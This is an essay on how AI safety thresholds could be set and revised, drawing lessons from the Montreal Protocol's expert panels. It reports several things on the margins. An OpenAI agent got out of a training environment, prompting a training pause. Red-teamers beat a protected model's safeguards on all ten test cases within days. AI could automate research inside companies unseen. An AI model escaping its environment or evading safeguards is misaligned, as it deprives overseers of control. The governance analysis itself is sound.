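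In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, an evaluation organisation, read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so the figures alone could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

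Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so American law required it to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amended version on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, in a second amendment, it announced that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

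The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. There is also a good argument for acting on a forecast, because the research behind faster progress is finished by the time the progress shows up in test scores, so safeguards triggered by the scores will come late.

But a forecast is also harder to check. METR could examine the data behind the August figure, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publicly discussing the company's forecasts for future models. The November filing does not specify which models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, so investor disclosure rules seem to have done more than AI law to make the decision public.

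Anthropic also decides the consequences. At this threshold, its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more security research and alignment testing. The policy recommends stronger measures for the industry as a whole, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In its filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

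Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing that it had met a demanding threshold when it could have waited for clearer data, and for letting an outside group examine much of its evidence. Nobody outside the company could have required it to do either, and a less careful company could write a vaguer threshold and never announce that it had met it.

### Who advises and who decides

The table compares these arrangements as of early December 2026.

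| Threshold | Who advises | Who decides | How often | Has it changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Member states' experts; the scientific panel can advise on classifying models | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary, with no fixed date | No |
| US executive order, 10^26 | Other departments and intelligence services | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, with no fixed date | No; revoked in January 2025 |
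| California's SB 53, 10^26 | Department of Technology | State legislature | Advice every year | No; first advice due by January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services, which can write some rules | Mainly the state legislature | No fixed date | Too recent to judge |
| Illinois's safety act | No agency with explicit rulemaking power | State legislature | No fixed date | Too recent to judge |
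| FRONTIER Act, 10^26 (bill) | The public, through comments on draft rules | An under secretary of commerce | As technology changes | Not yet law |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Its own staff, with some outside review by METR | Anthropic | Whenever it chooses | Yes, several times |

The Commission could have changed its threshold within months but has not done so since 2024, so the ability to act quickly does not explain how often thresholds change. Anthropic has revised its thresholds more often, probably because it has the data, needs nobody's consent and has to apply its policy to each new model. No public authority in the table meets all three conditions, and California is the only one that must publish advice by a fixed date.

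### David Sacks and the smaller developers

Any official who revises a threshold will face an argument about which companies should bear the burden. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

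Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to single them out. He also argued that because audits and safety reports cost small companies about as much as large ones, a rule covering both would hurt small companies more and help established laboratories such as Anthropic keep their lead.

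He is right about the numbers, and the EU's code drafters made a similar complaint about the same figure, although they wanted strong rules for the leading companies. His concern is also a practical one, because the EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. An American start-up with European customers therefore already has to consider the 10^25 threshold.

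His suggestion that the rules would favour Anthropic is weaker evidence against the bill. A company can benefit from a worthwhile rule, as DuPont did from the ban on CFCs.

Lawmakers can also protect small developers without raising the compute threshold, by adding a test of the developer's size. California reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used the same figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Act's test covers both revenue and spending on AI, according to BillTrack50. Under such a rule, a start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and avoid most of the costs that worry Sacks.

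The spending test counts what a company spends on development, so the law can cover companies that a revenue test alone would miss. A company with billions from investors and nothing to sell yet could train one of the world's most powerful models while reporting almost no revenue.

A size test based on revenue or spending could exempt the developer of a dangerous model from the heavier duties, because a small firm might cheaply train a model that can help people make weapons. California partly deals with this by keeping lighter duties for every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The EU's code similarly lets small companies comply in simpler ways instead of exempting them entirely.

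The size tests also add numbers that somebody has to keep up to date. As the industry grows, companies with $500 million in revenue will become less exceptional. California's yearly review covers both that figure and the compute threshold, so the Department of Technology could recommend changing either one.

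## Does the ozone comparison hold for AI?

No public authority yet revises an AI threshold the way the ozone treaty's Parties revised their limits, but some people think AI governance should copy the treaty. In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, the hosts imagine "a Montreal Protocol for AI" in which governments and companies would share technical assessments. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the treaty as a precedent for halting work on the most advanced AI, and adds that most other AI development could continue.

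The argument runs roughly like this. Expert panels helped governments control the chemicals that destroy ozone. Frontier AI resembles those chemicals in the ways that allowed the panels to succeed, so a similar panel would probably work for AI too. Nearly everything depends on the resemblance, which involves six separate claims:

1. People can count the hazard.
2. Something else can replace it.
3. Some companies can profit from the change.
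4. Experts agree about the harm well enough to act.
5. States gain more by joining than by staying out.
6. The panel can keep pace with the technology.

If one of these turns out to be false, the parts of the treaty that relied on it may not work for AI, but the rest of the comparison can still hold.

### Can anyone count the hazard?

The Parties listed each chemical by name and counted tonnes at a few factories and ports. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits the treaty's success partly to this clearly defined scope.

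Governments could also check compliance through air samples, which anyone can collect and which show emissions even if factories falsify their records. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, although the ban on it had been worldwide since 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China, according to the Stimson Center.

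AI capability has no unit like the tonne. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a good scale would work like temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI does this. Some statistical evidence supports this argument. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

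The best reply is that regulators can count what goes into a model. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that they would need to watch only 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three firms worldwide, while each sensitive good under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The largest computing sites are also hard to hide. Belfield expects a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people.

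A government could ration computation as the ozone treaty rationed tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier compute, with random audits and rising penalties for cheating.

This reply works for large training runs but not for the models they produce. The relationship between compute and capability changes over time, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for relying on compute. Once a model exists, copying it takes very little computation and, unlike the release of ozone-depleting chemicals, leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure.

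### What would replace a hazardous model?

TEAP judges substitutes one use at a time. The same approach makes the question about AI more manageable, because a company that uses a model to sort invoices does not need one that can plan a cyberattack.

A narrower model, trained for one job, could serve many such customers. Some would refuse it, because they pay for a general model so that they don't have to buy ten specialised ones. Narrow models are also not always safe. The 2023 US executive order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such a model might be dangerous even if it could do nothing else.

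Restricted access would probably be easier for buyers to accept, because most would hardly notice it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, blocks dangerous requests and gives only vetted users fuller access. But this works only if users can't get around the blocks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

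The most ambitious substitute is a model with a safer design. Finke describes a research programme that would extract the procedure a neural network has learned and then prove mathematically that it obeys stated safety rules. Many AI developers treat this as unachievable. Finke suggests that a treaty might relax its limits only once researchers had built such systems and the systems could deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. This is close to TEAP's test of whether an alternative is technically and economically feasible, which these systems would not pass for now.

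A deeper objection is that the dangerous ability in an AI model can be the one the buyer wants. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care whether the coolant contained chlorine. A bank that buys a model to find weaknesses in its software wants the same ability a criminal wants, so no substitute without that ability could do the job.

Halons are a better comparison here than CFCs. Their bromine made them both very good at stopping fires and very destructive to ozone. For some uses, nobody found an equally good substitute, so users reserved halons for those. Restricting access to dangerous AI abilities is a roughly similar approach.

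The ozone treaty also shows that a substitute can cause harm of its own. The world moved from CFCs to HFCs, and the Parties later agreed to cut HFCs because they warm the climate. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) includes this later agreement. *MAGIC* came out after the agreement but still describes the move to "safer HFC technology" as a success. An AI rule could similarly lead companies to a harmful substitute. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

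### Would any company gain from the change?

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who studied the Antarctic ozone hole in the 1980s, was the guest on the podcast that proposed a Montreal Protocol for AI. She doubted that the comparison holds for companies' incentives. She said the chemical companies had no strong reason to keep making CFCs once other products looked possible, whereas AI companies are thinking about the "enormous amounts of money" they could make.

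AI involves much larger sums than spray cans did. Americans bought 2.9 billion spray cans in 1973, in a business worth about $3 billion. Belfield expects the infrastructure for one frontier training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. This compares sales with investment, and prices have risen several times over since 1973, but the gap would remain after any reasonable correction.

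Solomon's other examples are more encouraging because the law came first and the profitable product followed. She calls it an urban myth that the CFC makers had substitutes ready in 1987. She also describes the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% when no one yet knew how. The industry said this was impossible but achieved it, somewhat late, with the catalytic converter.

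Governments could try to create a similar incentive for AI. Under the World Economic Forum's permit scheme, companies could lower their costs by investing in evaluation, security and safeguards. Auditors and sellers of narrower models would also gain from strict rules, but they have much less influence than the frontier developers. DuPont could make money from both the old chemical and its replacement, whereas it is not yet clear what a frontier developer would sell instead of its best model. Frontier developers therefore lack a similar incentive at present, and only fairly strong regulation seems likely to change that.

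### How much do experts have to agree on?

By late 1989 the ozone panels had concluded that man-made chlorine and bromine mainly caused the Antarctic ozone hole. There is no comparable finding about AI. Finke thinks American and Chinese experts surveyed about the risks and the best remedies would now give contradictory answers, with no clear majority, although their views may converge as the risks become clearer.

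Secrecy makes agreement harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw everything were unsure what it meant. Outside researchers who doubt METR's conclusion cannot repeat the work, whereas chemists who doubted an ozone measurement could take another one.

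However, the ozone science was less settled when governments first acted than it can seem. In 1974 scientists expected an ozone loss of about 5% over a century. The British researchers who found losses of about half over Antarctica at first suspected their instruments, according to *Lessons from Ozone*, and NASA's software had marked similar satellite readings as errors. Governments agreed on the 1987 limits before the panels existed, and a modest first limit needs less agreement than a ban.

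Experts can also agree on narrow questions while disagreeing about broader ones. A council asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction would probably deadlock. Finke prefers to have it judge specific problems that governments have already decided are important, as TEAP's committees did. In 1989, when the halon experts could not agree on an end date, they reported the range of views.

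The evidence also varies by type of harm. The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held a discussion of AI thresholds during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the organisers' summary, participants warned against applying one standard to every danger, because cybercrime is an established problem and risks from autonomous AI are more novel. An AI panel could probably reach useful findings on cyberattacks now, but it might have to publish split opinions on loss of control for some years.

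### Why would a state join?

The ozone treaty started with about 25 countries, according to Solomon, and they had to persuade the rest to join. The Center for Humane Technology's page for the podcast (2025) says instead that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal in 1987.

The ozone treaty encouraged countries to join partly through trade restrictions. Members could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and manufacturers had to stop exporting the chemicals, and items made with them, to those countries. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits. Because a few rich members used most of the world's supply, a country that stayed out lost most of its possible suppliers and customers. The Stimson Center considers the threat of these restrictions a significant incentive to join. The Multilateral Fund also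 made membership attractive.

Belfield proposes a very similar system for AI, in which an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier models and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Because there are so few chip suppliers, losing access to these chips would hurt a country at least as much as losing access to CFCs did.

Whether that would be enough depends on what a country could gain by breaking an agreement. *Why AGI is not like climate change* illustrates this with a simple game. If two rivals both hold back on AI, each gets 3 points. If only one races ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. In the climate version, both get their best result, 4 points, by cooperating. The numbers are invented, but they show why a country might break a promise to hold back on AI.

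A trade penalty can make holding back the better choice. If losing access to chips reduced a country's payoff by 2 points, racing ahead alone would earn it only 2, less than it would get by holding back.

But someone has to impose the penalty, and a threat to withhold chips would hardly deter the United States and its allies, which control much of the supply. China might respond to exclusion by building its own supply. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, which would make both countries reluctant to weaken their position. A chip ban also wouldn't stop a country from downloading a finished model and running it on chips it already has.

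The ozone treaty was also fairer than a chip agreement that let its founders keep building frontier models. Rich countries gave up the same chemicals as everyone else, and did so earlier, whereas such a chip agreement would look more like a cartel to outsiders. Restrictions of this kind could bring in smaller states once the United States and China had agreed on something, but they are unlikely to produce that agreement.

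### Could a panel keep up?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, find that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth over any period is then:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

At 3.33 doublings a year, growth is about tenfold in one year and about 10,000-fold in four years (13.3 doublings). The table applies the formula to the procedures described earlier.

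| Procedure | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Basic objection period for an EU delegated act | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Ozone panels' answer in November 1991 to a request made that June | 5 | 2.6 times |
| Ozone adjustment, from proposal to taking effect | At least 12 | At least 10 times |
| Longest interval between full ozone reviews | 48 | About 10,000 times |

Nobody should take the last figure literally. Public models can now manage tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, and 10,000 times that is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work. No evaluator could time a person on such a task, so the measure would fail long before tasks reached that length.

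The estimate of yearly growth is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time is within 10% of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 8 to 13 a year. The horizons themselves are less certain. They could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is a little over four months of progress at the current rate.

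The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Even at METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than a hundredfold between four-yearly reviews. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. AI's abilities in other areas, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, may be advancing at a different speed.

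There is also evidence on the other side. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought AI doing some of the research probably explained most of Anthropic's recent near-doubling in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

An AI panel that copied the ozone panels' full four-year cycle would spend most of its time describing models no longer in use. But a tenfold increase in task length does not make a model ten times as dangerous, and the panel wouldn't need to reconsider everything whenever a new model appeared. The ozone panels also answered some narrow questions in months.

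### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Slow decisions under the ozone treaty did damage, but the ozone layer is recovering. Solomon suggests asking, for any technology, how hard it would be to "unwind" a mistake.

Whether the comparison holds for AI depends on how a company releases a model. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, and users can often remove the safeguards with a little extra training. If a panel decides six months too late that a downloaded model is dangerous, a stricter threshold will apply only to models released afterward.

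Excessive caution also causes harm, some of it permanent. Changing the rule later does not help a patient who died while a useful medical model was awaiting approval. But governments can at least relax a limit that proves too strict.

Finke builds a treaty design on this difference, arguing that the Vienna Convention's approach of research first and limits later was tolerable for a slow, roughly linear problem but would not be for one that grows exponentially. Ozone loss was not always so gradual, as the Antarctic measurements showed. Under Finke's design, governments would cap training compute at the start and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on the proposals, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire.

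Under this plan, experts would mostly advise on when to loosen a limit, whereas the ozone panels mostly advised on when to tighten one. This would shift the burden of proof and the incentives. CFC users helped TEAP because a cut was coming. AI companies under a cap would have strong reason to help show that their models were safe, but also a strong temptation to overstate how safe they were. Finke also worries that someone who wanted to keep the cap might cause AI incidents on purpose.

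### Climate, aviation and nuclear power

Other writers start from climate policy. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, draws lessons for AI summits from the UN climate conferences, but mainly as a warning, because the Paris commitments have failed to avert global warming. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids" because the harm could be global and irreversible and might arrive within years. Climate is a good comparison for the stakes, but it offers few examples of limits that worked. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* explains that ozone was easier because there were fewer chemicals, fewer companies and safer replacements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also sees the ozone treaty as a useful model, but notes that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and brings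 more immediate competition.

Aviation has the most precise thresholds, but participants at the Paris discussion thought these would be hard to copy for AI, because frontier models keep changing, can do a very wide range of tasks and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair reason to start discussing AI thresholds early, but it doesn't give us reason to expect them to be as precise as aviation's.

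Belfield prefers the nuclear model because frontier AI, like nuclear material, depends on scarce and detectable physical inputs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) likewise borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. These treaties are better precedents than the ozone treaty for inspections and for restricting access to dangerous technology, but less helpful for a limit that somebody must keep recalculating.

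AI governance may not need to follow any single model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that it could develop as a patchwork of overlapping institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between separate bodies. It cites the UN's climate panel and the ozone treaty's science panel as examples for building scientific consensus, and the aviation, nuclear and financial agencies as examples for setting standards. It does not mention TEAP there, although TEAP's work on substitutes and exemptions falls between those two jobs.

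### Which parts transfer?

Expert advice is the part of the ozone method that transfers best to AI, because it depends least on the parts of the comparison that fail. Even if nobody can measure capability on a single scale, a panel can report what a model does in specified tests, which safeguards held, and which narrower product would serve a given customer. The panel would have to be asked short, specific questions, and governments would have to give it access to evidence that companies now redact.

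The ozone treaty's approach to exemptions could partly work for AI. A government could let hospitals or security researchers use a restricted model under a test like the one for essential uses, with yearly renewal and proof that no safer alternative would do. But while an exemption for 50 kilograms of methyl bromide limits the release to that amount, someone given a copy of a model could make any number of further copies. AI exemptions should therefore cover only access to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

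The adjustment procedure would be a useful legal device, especially for compute thresholds, because compute is measured in a standard unit. It suits capability thresholds less well because replacing an outdated test changes what the rule measures, and governments may feel they never agreed to that. There is also no AI treaty to adjust, so for now the procedure can serve only as a template for domestic law, and the ozone version, which takes at least a year, would be too slow.

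Trade restrictions are the hardest part to copy. In 1987 the countries that made and used most of the CFCs were willing to limit themselves before they closed their markets to others. The equivalent for AI would be for the United States and China to agree to the same limits, then use chip controls to bring in everyone else.

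## How could an AI panel revise thresholds and stay independent?

Expert advice is the part of the ozone method most likely to work for AI, but somebody has to decide what the advisers may do, when they report and how to keep them independent. Companies, governments and research groups have all proposed AI limits that could change over time, but most of the proposals are clearer about what to limit than about who would change the limit.

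### What the proposals say

The most detailed proposal from a company is in Anthropic's June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026). The framework recommends US rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academics, public bodies and civil society. The framework adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may need less compute to train. It leaves open whether the agency could change the numbers itself or would have to ask Congress.

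OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI labs to agree among themselves on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. The labs could loosen a limit as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but each increase would require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the common measure, despite its drawbacks. They do not name a first number, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

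*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, calls a limit that can rise a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because such a limit still stops a lab that cannot yet show its safeguards work. But no lab can be found in violation until someone sets a specific threshold and chooses who will judge compliance.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has been promoting a global "technology stability board". He also signed a statement that 20 countries issued at the UN in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026). The statement asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly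 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Bello's *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* (2026) reports that signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission had backed the call by late October.

The board does not exist yet. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still saying that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and whose recommendations national authorities are free to ignore. If Carney has that model in mind, the new board would advise governments, which would make the decisions, as under the ozone treaty.

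The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published several plans for slowing down, or "pacing", the most advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four tentative options for the US government:

- Pause all improvement of frontier models for a time.
- Make companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on serving customers (perhaps 70%) and on safety work that they publish (perhaps 25%). The government would adjust these shares as it measured what models could do.
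- Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Cap the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

The nine-month rule would need the least upkeep, because the limit would move automatically. At METR's current estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the newest model can handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as a nine-month-old model can (2^(9 ÷ 3.6)). If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, that ratio would fall to about 2.4, so a regulator would still have to check from time to time that nine months was the right delay.

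In November the same group published a simpler plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Each company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals after an outside auditor has checked them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

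A percentage cap weakens as companies buy more chips. Suppose the company in the example obeys the 15% cap while its total computing power grows fourfold in a year. Its allowance then equals 60% of its original total, almost as much as it used before the cap. Larsen and Dean do not expect the cap to be enough by itself, and they would use the extra year to put a more durable policy in place.

One of the suggested policies is a treaty drafted in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the compute used in training and track AI chips to verify the cap. This plan would need a technical body more than the others would, because the same compute cap allows more capable models every time training methods improve.

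| Proposal | Who advises | Who decides | How the limit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Industry, academics, public bodies and civil society | A government agency, possibly with Congress | Review at least once a year |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Not specified | AI labs, by agreement | Loosens when labs show adequate safeguards |
| Canada's board | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
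| Lifland and colleagues' minimum shares | Auditors and capability testers | US government | Adjusts as measured capability rises |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Auditors | Companies at first, perhaps regulators later | Companies or regulators pick a lower or higher percentage |

The UN General Assembly created an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their yearly report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they can explain how well a threshold picks out dangerous models but cannot tell governments where to set it. The panel also has no power to demand a company's data or test its unreleased models. It is more like the ozone treaty's science panel than like TEAP, which answers detailed questions about particular products.

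### What experts said about thresholds

Only one large expert survey seems to have included a direct question about who should set AI thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The rest were AI researchers from universities, non-profits and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

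The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows their average ratings of five ways to set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

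This is weaker support for a TEAP-style panel than it may seem, because the panels in the survey would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by AI, and would set the thresholds themselves. TEAP's members are technical experts who only advise. The surveyed experts still wanted technical advice. They rated academic and research institutions highest as a source of input (1.43). Companies (1.12) were slightly below civil society and intergovernmental organisations, and the public was rated 0.66.

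The second-highest rating in the survey, 1.54, went to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Participants also feared that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56) and that were updated often (1.47).

Participants were divided on compute thresholds. They agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), but gave only lukewarm support to using it to select models for closer study (0.68). Support for this use averaged −0.17 among people in the private sector and 0.79 among everyone else. Only about 25 of the 116 people who finished the survey worked in the private sector, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but one would expect less support from people whose employers might have to do the extra tests.

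The survey has other weaknesses. Schuett and colleagues never asked respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were. The survey also predates most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which have probably made compute thresholds less popular.

### Should a panel advise or decide?

A panel that could change a threshold itself would be faster than one that had to persuade a government. But nobody elects technical experts, so such a panel may lack legitimacy, and it could also be captured. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI published in June, warns that if a body can revise its own standards, the party that understands the technology best will always have a chance to influence it. For AI, that party is nearly always a frontier developer.

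As a remedy, Khan proposes the usual procedure of American administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and gives reasons for each change. OpenAI left this procedure out of its framework. It makes capture harder because rivals, academics and campaigners can see what a company asked for and argue against it. Companies also benefit because they learn of changes in advance and can plan for them.

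An adviser without formal power can still effectively make the decision. One option in Anthropic's framework would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act only if the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if there had been certain violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator with too little access. This would protect companies from an official with a grudge. But if a qualified evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, however strongly its scientists disagreed. The private evaluator would hold most of the power, and companies would have a strong incentive to choose a lenient one.

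TEAP's arrangement avoids this because the Parties can reject its advice in either direction. An AI version could keep that freedom but require the government to respond to the panel publicly within, say, 30 days. The European Commission has been able to change its compute threshold since 2024. Under such a rule, it would at least have had to explain why it left the threshold unchanged.

A law also has to specify what happens if the experts are late. Under OpenAI's June framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. It could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's staffing. If no model could come out until the evaluators finished, a government could block any model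 by underfunding them. A compromise would be to let a company release a model to a limited group of vetted customers when the evaluation is late, until the tests are done.

### Scheduled, triggered and emergency reviews

The ozone treaty relied mainly on fixed dates, and Anthropic's yearly review would do the same. But METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so a yearly review would need something to cover the months in between.

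One answer is to let certain events start a review automatically. The countries behind the UN statement have something like this in mind when they speak of convening states once a model crosses a threshold. Bello objects that states cannot respond together to a threshold that they "have not collectively defined and do not know has been crossed". The trigger therefore has to be something that outsiders can observe. Suitable triggers might include:

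- a serious incident involving a model below the threshold
- a drop by half in the compute needed to reach a given test score
- a standard test on which the three best models all score over 90%
- a request from a third of the panel's members

Companies often use their most capable models internally for months before they release them, if they release them at all. Bello cites a September paper in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others warn that AI could automate AI research inside companies without outsiders noticing. In that case, a review triggered by release would come too late. The rule could instead trigger a review when a new model first does some of the company's research. In Schuett's survey, support for checking models was strong before release (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41) but weaker during training (0.83), though experts might answer differently now.

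In an emergency, nobody can wait for a full report. At present, each company handles emergencies alone. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its AI agents got out of a training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its rivals had no duty to stop and check whether they had the same problem.

An emergency power would let an official tighten a threshold for everyone within days. To prevent abuse, the change could lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the panel reported on it and the government confirmed it. Anthropic proposes a similar power for individual models, which would let an agency provisionally restrict a model if danger were imminent. The restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

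### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

Under the ozone treaty, the Parties need the same majorities to relax a limit as to tighten one. There are two good reasons to make AI limits harder to relax than to tighten. A limit that is too loose does harm that is harder to undo, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Companies will also constantly ask for looser limits and can afford to argue their case well, whereas the people who would suffer from a cyberattack do not yet know who they are.

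The opposing argument is that a limit nobody can loosen will gradually stop making sense. If a test turns out to be a poor guide to danger, companies will keep paying for it, and patients or businesses will wait longer for useful products. Governments may also hesitate to tighten a limit if they know a mistake will be hard to undo, so a rule meant to encourage caution could reduce it. Making every tightening expire unless renewed would lessen this problem, though companies would then lobby hard against each renewal.

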